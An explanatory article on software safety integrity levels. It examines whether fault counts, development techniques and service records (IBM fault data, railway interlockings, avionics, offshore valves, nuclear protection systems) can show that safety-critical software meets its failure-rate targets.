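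Rushby (2014) argues more generally that standards for safety-critical software can't be evaluated by measuring reductions in faults or failures, because the software has to be so good that nobody expects checks after construction to find faults or the software to fail in operation. This is convincing for the top levels but less so for the lowest. Bishop puts good commercial practice at about three faults per thousand lines of code, so there are plenty of faults to count.

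The C-130J teams compared only levels A and B, the two that differ least. Level A has one more objective than level B, which has 37 more than level D. Maturity research suggests that the first steps towards discipline remove the most defects. If that is also true of DO-178B, levels A and B could have similar fault rates while level D's was much higher, and comparing A with B would not reveal this.

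The result still matters to anyone who reads failure rates into the levels despite DO-178B's warning. If level A stands for 10⁻⁹ failures per flying hour and level B for 10⁻⁷, the limit for the next most severe category of failure, then level A's one extra coverage criterion and eleven more independent checks must make dangerous failures a hundred times rarer. The C-130J analysis can't rule that out, but the satellite study gives little reason to believe it, because the only problem that this criterion alone caught was harmless.

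## How do the faults left in software relate to its failure rate?

A software fault has no effect until its triggering conditions occur. Some conditions occur every day, while others may never occur in the life of the aircraft. So even if the C-130J analysts had found a tenth as many faults in level A code as in level B code, they couldn't have concluded that level A code fails a tenth as often.

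### Two programs for the same trip

Suppose two suppliers offer software for the pressure trip. The first program has one fault. It misses the limit if the pressure rises unusually fast, which happens in one emergency out of 50. The second program has a hundred faults, but each causes a failure only under its own odd combination of readings and timing, which occurs in one emergency out of two million.

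The first program has a PFD of 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band. The second has a PFD of about 100 ÷ 2,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 band. The second program has a hundred times as many faults but fails about 1/400 as often.

If the conditions that trigger different faults don't overlap, a program's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its N faults:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N

Counting the faults gives N but not the size of any term, which depends on the operational profile, meaning the inputs and conditions the program meets in use and how often it meets each. The first program would never fail in a plant where pressure can only rise slowly, even with its code unchanged. If one of the second program's faults appears only while somebody is recalibrating a transmitter, that program could be much less reliable in a plant that recalibrates every hour than its supplier found it to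 be.

Derek Jones, who collects data on software engineering, measured this effect in *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), a post on his blog Shape of Code. He used a study in which AI coding agents had written many versions of one program, which decides from a set of radar points whether a missile is approaching. The original tests spread the points evenly over a square. Jones repeated the million tests on four of the versions with the points bunched together. For three of them, the failure rate rose as the points moved closer together, to as much as 3.9 times the original, whereas changing only the random numbers behind the original tests moved the results by 10 to 20%. The fourth version, in Python, failed less often with the new inputs. Each version's faults stayed the same throughout, and whether its failure rate rose or fell depended on which faults it contained.

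In a court case over Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, the Post Office's barrister wrongly estimated the chance of failure from a single known bug. The Post Office had prosecuted many of the people who ran its branches over money missing from their accounts, and they blamed Horizon. The barrister divided the 16 branches affected by the bug by about 3 million monthly branch accounts, and got a chance of roughly 1 in 190,000. In another post on Shape of Code, Jones explains that estimating how likely a system is to fail requires the number of mistakes in it and, for each one, the probability that users' inputs will trigger it. Jones knew of nobody outside research projects who had ever obtained all these figures.

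### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

IBM came closer than most companies to having it. In 1984 Ed Adams published *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, which asked whether customers should install fixes for bugs they had not yet run into. IBM charged for software by use, so it had records of how much customers ran each product, and Adams could estimate how often each fault would cause trouble. His data cover nine mainframe products between 1975 and 1980. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, sort the faults into eight groups. The averages over the nine products are:

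| Time between failures from one such fault, for one user | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each cause a failure for a given customer about once in 5,000 years. IBM presumably learned of them only because it had so many customers.

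The two groups of faults that cause failures least often contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two that cause failures most often contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. A development method that prevented only the two least frequent groups would cut the defect density by a factor of 2.6, but users would barely notice. Preventing only the two most frequent groups would more than halve the failure rate and hardly change the defect density. Comparing two methods by defect density alone could therefore favour the one that leaves the higher failure rate.

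For the strictest levels, however, even the faults that cause failures least often matter. A fault in the top row of the table causes one failure in 5,000 years, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If it is dangerous, it alone exceeds the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous fault in the bottom row causes a failure about once in 14,000 hours, seven times the rate SIL 1 allows.

Cobb and Mills used the figures to argue that testers should draw tests at random from expected use, which finds the common faults first, rather than try to cover every path through a program. They assumed, without measuring it, that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a common one, so most of the effort goes on faults that hardly anyone would meet. On that assumption, they calculated that testing from expected use is 21 times more effective at lengthening the time between failures.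 They were also promoting a development method built around such tests. A safety function is used in emergencies, so by the same argument it is better tested by simulating realistic emergencies on a test rig than by a long spell of quiet running.

The IBM figures have weaknesses. The failure rates, which go as low as one failure in 5,000 years, are estimates from a statistical model. The shares of faults in each group are also suspiciously alike across the nine products. For example, the rarest group always has between 31% and 34% of the faults. The data also don't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. In the mailing-list discussion with Ladkin, Jones called the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software.

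*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (Wagner and Fischer, 2006) reports the same general pattern in several Siemens telecommunications projects. When the faults were ranked from most to least frequent, each one's failure rate was roughly a fixed fraction of the previous one's, so there were a few common faults and many rare ones. An earlier NASA study had also found this. Wagner and Fischer built a model on the pattern, and its predictions were reasonably good on every project they tried, although on each one some other model did better.

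### Old faults that AI has found

AI systems have recently found faults that people had overlooked for decades. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The fault let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

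The FFmpeg fault shows that executing a line of code, even millions of times, proves little if the triggering conditions weren't present. Both faults also survived long and heavy use, as we would expect from Adams's table. But announcements like this feature the oldest and most striking examples, so they can't be used to estimate how many such faults remain or how often they cause failures.

Ordinary users might trigger a fault once in a thousand years, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it at will. The attacker changes the operational profile, and the failure rate changes with it. A pressure trip with no outside connection is mostly protected from this, so removing hundreds of rare faults might do little to lower its failure rate. It might even raise it. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures to mistakes that programmers had made while fixing earlier failures.

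### Counting faults before release

Developers usually have to judge software before anyone has used it, based on the faults found in testing. To see how much these faults reveal, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, followed two releases of a large commercial telephone-switching system, module by module, through testing and the first year of use. Most of the faults found in use were in very few modules, and testers had found few faults in most of those modules. The modules with the most faults in testing had among the fewest afterwards. In the two releases, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards.

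Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, offered an explanation. Suppose two modules each start with 20 faults, and testers spend a month on one and an afternoon on the other. They find 18 faults in the first and 2 in the second. The first module looks nine times worse, but it is released with 2 faults and the second with 18. Fenton and Neil concluded that a module's fault density before release is "worse than nothing" as a guide to its quality. They had no data on testing effort, so their explanation remained a guess.

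Later studies didn't bear out the reversal. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the analysis on five releases of another switching product from the same company. Modules with no faults after release contained only 2% to 26% of the faults found before it. In an earlier replication, on consumer products, the figure was between 13% and 36%. In both replications, modules with many faults in testing tended to have many afterwards. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no data from actual use, so they counted the faults found in tests at customers' sites instead. Faults from actual use could only have lowered their percentages, so the missing data doesn't explain why their results contradict the original study.

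Software with many faults found early can therefore have either many or few found late, probably depending on how testers divide their time. This makes integrity levels harder to compare, because a SIL 3 team has to test harder than a SIL 1 team and may find more faults as a result. In another paper from the same year, *A critique of software defect prediction models*, Fenton and Neil argue that models for predicting defects can't account for the unknown relationship between defects and failures.

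### The worst a fault can do

Nobody knows the failure rate of an undiscovered fault, but *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows how to put an upper limit on the fault's expected contribution to the software's failure rate. Testing tends to remove faults that often cause failures, and faults that rarely cause them add little to the failure rate, so the worst fault to have left is one between these extremes.

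Take one fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, and test the program for T hours under realistic conditions, fixing the fault if it appears. The chance that it stays hidden is e^(−λT). If it stays hidden, it goes on to cause failures at rate λ, and if not, it causes none. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after the test is therefore

λe^(−λT)

With a test of 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, this gives:

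| Fault would cause a failure once in | Chance that it survives the test | Expected failure rate afterwards, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.00000005 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 0.000037 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 0.000009 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 0.000001 |

The expected rate is highest when λ = 1/T, which calculus confirms: the derivative, (1 − λT)e^(−λT), is zero there. Putting λ = 1/T back into the formula gives 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that on average, whatever its rate. For N faults, the limit is N times as large. If developers need d failures on average before they manage to fix a fault, the test is worth only T/d hours, and the full formula is

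failure rate ≤ Nd ÷ (eT)

In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), Bishop and Bloomfield list the conditions this requires. Each fault's rate must stay constant, so the conditions of use can't change between testing and service. The faults must not share triggering conditions. Somebody must notice every failure and repair the fault at once, or d must be set high enough to allow for the delay. A repair must not affect the other faults.

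Adams's finding that most failures came from earlier fixes casts doubt on the last of these conditions, because N no longer describes the program if programmers add new faults while they remove old ones. The condition about constant use is just as hard to meet, as the leap-year program and Jones's radar points show.

The formula's limit also applies to the average over many programs, so an individual program can fail more often. A fault with the worst possible rate has a 63% chance of being removed during the test. In the other 37% of cases it remains, and the program fails 2.7 times as often as the limit.

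But real faults don't all have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield report in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* that fault rates seem to be spread over a very wide range, which allows a less pessimistic limit. Bishop says there are empirical reasons to think the true failure rate is at best about a tenth of the limit. The IBM data suggest that the gap can be wider. If a program's faults had the rates in Adams's table, their combined rate after 10,000 hours would be about a fiftieth of the limit. However, IBM's own tests had already removed most of the common faults from the products Adams studied.

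### How many dangerous faults each level allows

Turning the formula round gives the largest number of dangerous faults that a program can have and still be sure, on average, of meeting its target. For d = 1 the number is e × λ × T, where λ is now the limit for the SIL. Bishop worked this out for 10,000 hours of testing:

| SIL | Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Most dangerous faults allowed | Chance that there are none |
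|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.73% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

The figure of 0.27 dangerous faults per program is an average over many programs. If none of them has more than one dangerous fault, 27 programs in 100 have one and 73 have none. To meet SIL 1 after 14 months of testing, developers need a process that leaves no dangerous fault in about three out of four programs. For SIL 4, the process can leave a dangerous fault in only about one program in 3,700.

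A track record gives some idea of whether a process is that good. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, if n earlier programs were all free of dangerous faults, the chance that the next one will be too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). SIL 1 would take two such programs, SIL 2 would take 35, SIL 3 366 and SIL 4 almost 3,700. Somebody would also have to know that none of those programs had a dangerous fault, which is hard to establish.

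After 10,000 hours of testing, a program could contain about 13 dangerous faults and still meet SIL 1 if the faults had the mix of rates in Adams's data. It couldn't contain even one if they all had the worst possible rate, as in the worst-case table. An assessor who knew exactly how many faults a program contained would still be uncertain about its failure rate by a factor of about fifty.

Allowing for the possibility that a program has no dangerous faults greatly raises its predicted chance of running without failure. Bishop and Bloomfield compare their method with the Bayesian one that Littlewood and Strigini used, in which a program that has run for T hours without failing has an even chance of running for another T and a 1% chance of running for 100T. Bishop and Bloomfield's method gives at least a 75% chance of lasting another T if the program is known to have had exactly one fault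 at the start. If there was only one chance in ten that it had a fault, their method gives at least a 97.5% chance of lasting another T and about a 90% chance of lasting 100T.

All of this depends on the estimate of N. Bishop and Bloomfield admit that it is hard to be sure the estimate is right, especially when it is below one. A single dangerous failure in testing would show that it was wrong, and their method has no standard way to revise it. They suggest testing for long enough to cover the case of one fault, even if everybody believes there are none. For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, that would take about 42,000 years.

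### A SIL 1 project, before and after release

Bishop applied the formula to a real, unnamed safety-related system. Its developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1 and written 200,000 lines of new code. They found about 800 faults during checking and testing, 25 of them dangerous. From the falling rate of discovery, Bishop estimated that another 20 to 40 faults remained when the system entered operational testing, one or two of them dangerous.

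That final test lasted 1,060 hours, so the formula gives a mean time to failure of at least e × 1,060 ÷ N hours. This is 72 to 144 hours for all faults and 1,440 to 2,880 hours for dangerous faults. SIL 1 requires a mean time to dangerous failure of at least 100,000 hours. By this prediction, software from a SIL 1 process could fail dangerously 35 to 70 times more often than SIL 1 allows. The system was still acceptable because other protections outside the software stopped most dangerous failures from doing harm.

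In the next 3,000 hours of operation, seven more faults appeared, about one every 430 hours, and there were no dangerous failures. Bishop concludes that the predictions were conservative, provided the estimate of remaining faults is good.

This is a fair test for the faults as a whole. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 version of the theory, between 9 and 18 faults should have appeared in those 3,000 hours if every fault had the worst possible rate. Seven appeared, which is within the limit but not far below it.

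The record is much less informative about dangerous faults. Even with the worst possible rates, the chance of seeing no dangerous failure in 3,000 hours was 54% if there was one dangerous fault and 29% if there were two. Seeing none is therefore consistent with the prediction being either too pessimistic or exactly right. Bishop puts the mean time to dangerous failure at 3,000 hours or more with 63% confidence, but only 1,000 hours or more with 95% confidence. He also tried an assumption he calls unjustifiable, that 3% of failures were dangerous because 3% of faults were. Even that gives only 14,000 hours, about a seventh of what SIL 1 requires.

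One project isn't enough evidence that SIL 1 techniques generally miss the SIL 1 band. This project's true failure rate is unknown and may have met the target, but its developers didn't have the evidence to claim that it did. Bishop describes the development data as fairly typical of SIL 1 projects.

### A thousandfold cut

If testing time stays the same, a tenfold cut in dangerous faults at each step up in SIL means a thousandfold cut from SIL 1 to SIL 4. At Motorola, projects at the highest maturity level had about a seventh as many defects as projects at level 2, which would not be enough for even one step. A thousandth of Bishop's figure for good commercial practice is three faults per million lines, while Praxis's best result on a system in real use was about forty per million.

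Stricter techniques could reduce dangerous faults faster than faults in general, for instance if engineers prove the safety properties first. At Hewlett-Packard, however, serious defects fell more slowly than the rest. Bishop thinks the size of the task partly justifies the extra rigour the standard demands at higher levels, but says it isn't easy to tell how much reduction that rigour achieves.

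Developers can also cut the failure rate to a tenth by testing for ten times as long, if they keep fixing the faults they find. In the SIL 1 project, reaching the target this way would have taken four to eight years of operation. A thousand copies in service could accumulate that much operation in days, provided that they all run under the next customer's conditions and that every failure gets reported.

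### The same techniques in a larger program

The technique tables in IEC 61508-3 do not vary with program length. Bishop objects that the number of faults tends to grow in proportion to program size, so a process that leaves three faults in a 1,000-line program will leave about 3,000 in a million-line program. He finds it "extremely suspect" that a given set of techniques should by definition achieve a given failure rate.

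Bishop's SIL 1 project shows how much difference program size could make. For a 10,000-line program developed with the same process, he expects about 40 faults during development, one of them dangerous, and about 0.05 dangerous faults left at release. That is well under the SIL 1 limit of 0.27 for software tested for 10,000 hours. However, the real project had only 1,060 hours of testing, which lowers the limit to 0.029, and the smaller program would exceed that.

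A pressure trip of 5,000 lines, developed with techniques meant for SIL 1, would have between 0.025 and 0.05 dangerous faults. After 10,000 hours of testing, it would come close to SIL 2 or just reach it. A control system of a million lines would have five to ten dangerous faults, about 20 to 40 times too many for SIL 1. The difference in size alone puts the two programs more than two levels apart.

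The evidence that faults increase in strict proportion to program size is mixed. Under Agrawal and Chari's equation, customers find only twice as many defects in a program ten times as large. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found weak correlations (0.06 to 0.37) between a module's size and its number of faults in a switching system. They studied only new or recently changed modules and measured all the code in each, including unchanged code, so the link may be stronger for new code. Larger programs do tend to have more faults, so a table of techniques that ignores size will be too strict for some programs or too lax for others.

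Bishop proposes keeping SIL for safety functions and giving software a separate index, based on the number of dangerous faults likely to remain. Developers would then have to show that their methods leave no more than the target number in a program of that size. He would also start the bands for software at 10⁻³ failures per hour instead of 10⁻⁵, because some legitimate safety systems, including the one he analysed, don't need a lower failure rate. If two different programs back each other up, only the dangerous faults they share would count towards the target, so each could be developed less strictly.

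He also recommends designing software so that its faults do less harm. Only 3% of the faults in the SIL 1 project were dangerous. That share could have been smaller, with the same number of faults in the code, if the designers had made more kinds of error lead to a safe shutdown.

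## What failure rates have high-integrity systems achieved in service?

Service records let engineers estimate a system's failure rate without knowing which techniques the developers used or how many faults remain. If enough copies of a SIL 4 system have run for long enough, engineers can divide its dangerous failures by its operating hours and compare the result with the SIL 4 band. No test team can run a system for the 34,000 failure-free years that SIL 4 requires, but 3,400 installed copies accumulate that much operating time in a decade.

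### Railway signalling

Railways run a lot of SIL 4 equipment. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019), a retired signalling engineer, tried to work out how often it fails dangerously. He found usable figures for four makes of interlocking, the system that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. He also found figures for the on-board units of ERTMS, the European train control system.

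| Equipment | Units | First year counted | Equipment hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERTMS on-board units | 12,950 by 2018 | 2010 | 300 million |
| SSI interlockings | 750 by 2007 | 1985 | 150 million |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014 | 1994 | 150 million |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | 400 by 2014 | 1989 | 60 million |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 1989 | 50 million |
| Total | | | 710 million |

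Much of this is guesswork. Short assumed that the number of each type of interlocking grew steadily until the date of his source, then stayed constant. For the L90, he knew only that it controlled 20,000 signals, so he assumed 50 signals per interlocking. He calculated 900 million hours for the ERTMS units but counted only a third of those hours, because trains are parked for much of the day and the published number of units was the number under contract.

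Short knew of no accident that an unsafe failure of this equipment had caused. Dividing zero by 710 million would imply that there will never be one, so he assumed one accident instead:

1 ÷ (7.1 × 10⁸ hours) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour

The SIL bands limit the rate of dangerous failures, though, and most of those failures do no harm. To estimate the failure rate from the accident rate, Short used data on train drivers who pass a red signal. Between 1992 and 2001, British drivers did this in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year, and four accidents resulted, or about one for every 500 signals passed. He assumed that unsafe signalling failures lead to accidents about as often, allowed a range of 100 to 1,000 failures per accident, and rounded the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour. This gave between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band.

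The assumption of one accident is lenient. If the true rate were 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no accident in 710 million hours, so that rate is an upper limit at only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the level used in the testing tables, the limit is three times higher. With 500 unsafe failures per accident, that corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

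The ratio is also uncertain. Four accidents could easily occur by chance if the long-run average was anywhere from one to ten, so the British figures are consistent with about 200 to 1,800 red signals passed per accident. A driver who overruns a red signal has often begun to brake, but a driver who sees a false green has no reason to, so false greens may be more dangerous. If they are, the ratio and the failure rate should both be lower.

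Short's result is an upper bound that depends mostly on how many operating hours he could find. SIL 2 equipment with the same hours and no accidents would have produced the same figure. The estimate therefore doesn't show that SIL 4 signalling performs like SIL 2 equipment, and because Short looked only at SIL 4, it can't show that SIL 4 performs better either.

Actual failure counts would settle much of this. Short had first-hand accounts of "two or three" unsafe failures, depending on whether one that happened in testing before the system opened is included. If those three were the only ones in the equipment he counted, the rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within SIL 4. If there were 500, as the ratio implies, it would be 7 × 10⁻⁷. Suppliers and railways keep failure records but rarely publish them, and even these must have gaps, because no one will report a signal that wrongly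 shows green for a moment when nobody is there to see it. The European Union's railway agency publishes a total, just under 500 unsafe signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but it doesn't separate electronic systems from older equipment.

More than a third of the hours come from interlockings that entered service by 1989, before IEC 61508 existed. Short argues that the standards wrote down what good signalling engineers already did, and that some of those engineers helped to write them. That is probably true, but it means the record is evidence for those engineers' practices, with or without a SIL attached.

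### Adding the equipment nobody counted

Short then guessed at the failure rate a full count would give. He doubled the interlocking hours to cover other makes, and assumed that each interlocking had 25 remote terminals, which connect it to signals and points, and 25 axle counters, which detect trains. Dividing 500 failures by the resulting 42 billion hours gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he rounded to 10⁻⁸, the upper limit of the SIL 4 band. Short calls this a conjecture, and 98% of the hours are guesses.

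Counting small units separately also makes the failure rate look lower. An interlocking with its 50 terminals and axle counters protects one area of track, but counting them as 51 pieces of equipment spreads the same assumed accident over 51 times as many hours. However, SILs apply to safety functions, and one interlocking performs a separate function for each signal it controls. The fair way to count depends on what the railway treated as one function when it set the target.

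Short expected metros, whose signalling generally aims for SIL 4, to add a great many operating hours, but new equipment could also add accidents. In 2017 a train in Singapore ran into a stationary one at Joo Koon station and injured dozens of people, after the new signalling system had lost a software safeguard that should have kept them apart. In March 2019, two trains collided in Hong Kong during a night-time trial of new signalling, and investigators blamed programming errors.

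In the slides for his talk, Short answers the objection that 1,000 units running the same software are evidence about only one program. He says the program runs in 1,000 different situations. This is a good answer for faults that depend on the track layout or the traffic, but not for a fault like the leap-year bug, which would appear in every copy on the same day.

### Aircraft software

Shooman's *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (1996) used the FAA's databases of problems with aircraft in service. Short and Habli et al. both cite its finding that software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe had achieved failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Such a claim needs 30 million failure-free hours, which an airline fleet can accumulate but a test laboratory can't.

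Shooman's figure is still a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁹ that regulators want. It probably leaves out some failures, since a crew may restart a malfunctioning computer and never report the problem. It is also weak evidence about DO-178B's levels, because in 1996 that standard was only four years old and most aircraft in service had older software.

The record since then is much longer. Daniels and Tudor count about 27,000 commercial jets in service and report that no passenger aircraft has been destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. If aircraft with such software have flown a billion hours in total, we can be 95% confident that this kind of loss happens less than three times per billion hours, which is close to the regulators' figure.

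However, it covers only losses in which the software departed from its requirements. Daniels and Tudor describe four crashes in which software did what its requirements specified and the requirements were unsafe:

- At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. The software held back the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing legs were carrying weight, which delayed the braking.
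- At São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran. One of its two thrust reversers was out of use, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever back. The software required both levers to be at idle or reverse before it would deploy either reverser.
- In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a sensor failed and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified.

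Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the main weakness in aviation software and that developers should concentrate on improving them. But whether a failure comes from the requirements or the implementation makes no difference to a passenger, and IEC 61508 doesn't separate the two either. A record that leaves out failures caused by faulty requirements can support the claim that DO-178 teams build what the requirements describe, but not the claim that the resulting functions are safe.

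Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after 22 months in service, when airlines had 387 of them. Even if all 387 had flown day and night from the start, they would have logged about 6 million hours. Two crashes in that time is a rate of at least 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 300 times the regulators' limit of 10⁻⁹.

Accident records also omit near misses. In August 2005, software on a Malaysian Airlines flight fed false accelerometer data to the flight computer and the autopilot, and the aircraft temporarily went out of control. Robert Dewar, a software supplier, told Military & Aerospace Electronics in *Safety- and security-critical avionics software spurs demand for new generations* that testing had not found the fault. The crew landed safely, so the flight does not appear among the losses.

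Accident records can't be used to compare levels, either, because Level D software, whose failure would be a minor nuisance, could fail every week without causing an accident.

### Failures found in tests

A plant can have a clean accident record even if its safety functions are much worse than required. Suppose a vessel's pressure trip fails once in 100 demands, 20 times as often as its requirement allows. If an overpressure occurs every 10 years, the vessel will explode about once in 1,000 years. A company with 20 such vessels could run them for 25 years and have a 61% chance of seeing no explosion.

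Operators can learn more by testing the equipment and recording failures. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, collects these records from oil and gas companies. For *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), experts reviewed about 30,000 maintenance records by hand and classified each failure.

Ottermo and colleagues' figures for shutdown valves cover 1,846 valves at ten facilities. In 92 million hours, the valves had 248 dangerous failures that stayed hidden until a test or a real demand revealed them. In these failures, the valve did not close, closed too slowly or leaked too much. Ottermo and colleagues put the rate at 2.3 per million hours.

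If a failure can happen at any time between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The PFD is therefore roughly the failure rate times half the time between tests. With one test a year, this is

2.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.01

A single valve is therefore on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, even before counting the transmitter, the computer or the software. Failure rates also differed a lot between facilities, from 1.1 per million hours at the best (a PFD of 0.005) to 6.9 at the worst (0.03). The worst figure is based on only eight failures, but another facility had a rate of 5.2 from 23 failures, so the difference is not just chance. The same type of valve with the same test interval would meet SIL 2 at one site and only SIL 1 at another.

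*Operational data-driven prediction for failure rates of equipment in safety instrumented systems*, which SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology published in 2019, also found different failure rates for similar equipment at six facilities. When the Norwegian regulator surveyed companies' own tests for 2013, some facilities had failure rates "well above the expected values", as Offshore Energy reported in *PSA*. An engineer who uses an industry average from a handbook may therefore calculate the wrong SIL for a particular plant.

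The valve figures can't show whether a higher SIL brings fewer failures, because Ottermo and colleagues group the valves by size, design and duty, not by SIL. They separate emergency shutdown valves from ordinary process shutdown valves, and both groups had a rate of 2.3.

### Systematic failures in the field data

Ottermo and colleagues treated two facilities, an onshore plant and a floating installation, as outliers. When a facility has far more failures than the others, often because the same systematic cause keeps recurring, they count each of its failures as a quarter of one. The figures imply that they did this to 44 of the 248 valve failures, which reduces the total to 215, but they still counted all of the operating hours. Counting every failure in full would give 2.7 failures per million hours instead of 2.3.

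A new plant will probably have some systematic fault of its own, even if it does not have the one that caused such failures in the old plant. This weakens the case for discounting them in a new design, as does the fact that the development rules in IEC 61508 should prevent repeated systematic failures. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations*, which SINTEF published in 2021, treats the handling of repeating failures and "bad actors" as one of the main difficulties in using field data.

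Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, give a better idea of how many failures are systematic. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six installations for common-cause failures, in which several similar devices fail for the same reason within a limited time. Of 795 hidden dangerous failures in valves, detectors and transmitters, 211 (27%) were common-cause failures. For fire dampers, the share was more than half. The causes they list are mostly systematic and include poor design, unsuitable materials and bad maintenance procedures. The common-cause share is only a rough guide to the systematic share, because a design mistake can disable a single device and shared corrosion might count as random.

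Common causes matter most when designers install two valves in series so that either can stop the flow. If the valves fail separately, both will rarely be out of action at once. If a share β of the failures disables both, the PFD for the pair is roughly

PFD ≈ (1 − β)²(λτ)² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. Using 2.3 failures per million hours and yearly tests, the result depends heavily on β:

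| Share of failures that disable both valves | Where the share comes from | PFD of the pair | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fully independent valves | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 5% | SINTEF's 2013 handbook | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 8% | Ottermo and colleagues | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 12% | Hauge and colleagues | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |

Hauge and colleagues proposed values of β two to four times higher than the 2013 handbook's for every type of equipment, and warned that earlier calculations may have been too optimistic. The number of common-cause failures varied greatly between installations, and some had none for certain types of equipment. The pressure trip needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and even with the 2013 value of β, the valves alone would exceed it.

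### The part with the software in it

These are all mostly failures of mechanical parts and sensors. Ottermo and colleagues had little operating data for the computers that read the sensors and command the valves, and relied on expert judgement and manufacturers' figures. The more than 3 billion hours of records therefore provide the least evidence about these computers, the component to which IEC 61508-3 applies.

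*Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience* (Bickel, 2008) reviewed the first digital systems for shutting down reactors at seven American nuclear plants. Between 1984 and 2006, these systems ran for 1.27 million hours and had 141 reported events, about one per year of operation. Twenty-six of the events (18%) involved some kind of common cause, mostly affecting sensors or channels meant to back each other up. Not all of the events were failures to shut down the reactor, so dividing them by the hours doesn't give a dangerous failure rate.

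An article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, proposes a target of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for the logic that decides when to shut a reactor down, because operating experience can support that figure. Some applicants had wanted to claim about 10⁻⁵, which is fifty times lower and at the strict end of SIL 4. The article adds that a lower figure for the logic would hardly change the system's total, since other parts would then account for most of the failures.

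For the same reason, a plant's own records may never show how reliable its software is. If the pressure trip has a single valve that fails once in 100 demands, software that fails once in 1,000 raises the trip's failure rate only from 1% to 1.1%. That software would be too unreliable for a SIL 3 function, but the company would need tens of thousands of demands to detect the difference.

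## Can a failure probability be computed from development quality?

Nuclear engineers need a figure for how often the software in a protection system fails, but they can rarely get one from service records. They estimate the risk of a reactor accident by combining the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and sensors, and they must include digital protection systems in the same calculation. Some researchers have therefore tried to calculate the software's failure probability from the quality of its development, using an explicit model instead of a table of techniques.

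Critics can check each step of an explicit model, which they can't do with a standards committee's judgement. But if experts supply the numbers for every step, the result rests on the same kind of opinion as the tables, unless the numbers can be tested against failures in service.

### A network from quality to defects

Researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory and several Korean institutes wrote *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software…* (2018) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show how uncertain quantities influence one another. Each quantity has a table giving the probability of its possible values, depending on the quantities that influence it. Evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others. For example, a poor hazard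 analysis makes it less likely that the team designed the software well, which raises the expected number of defects.

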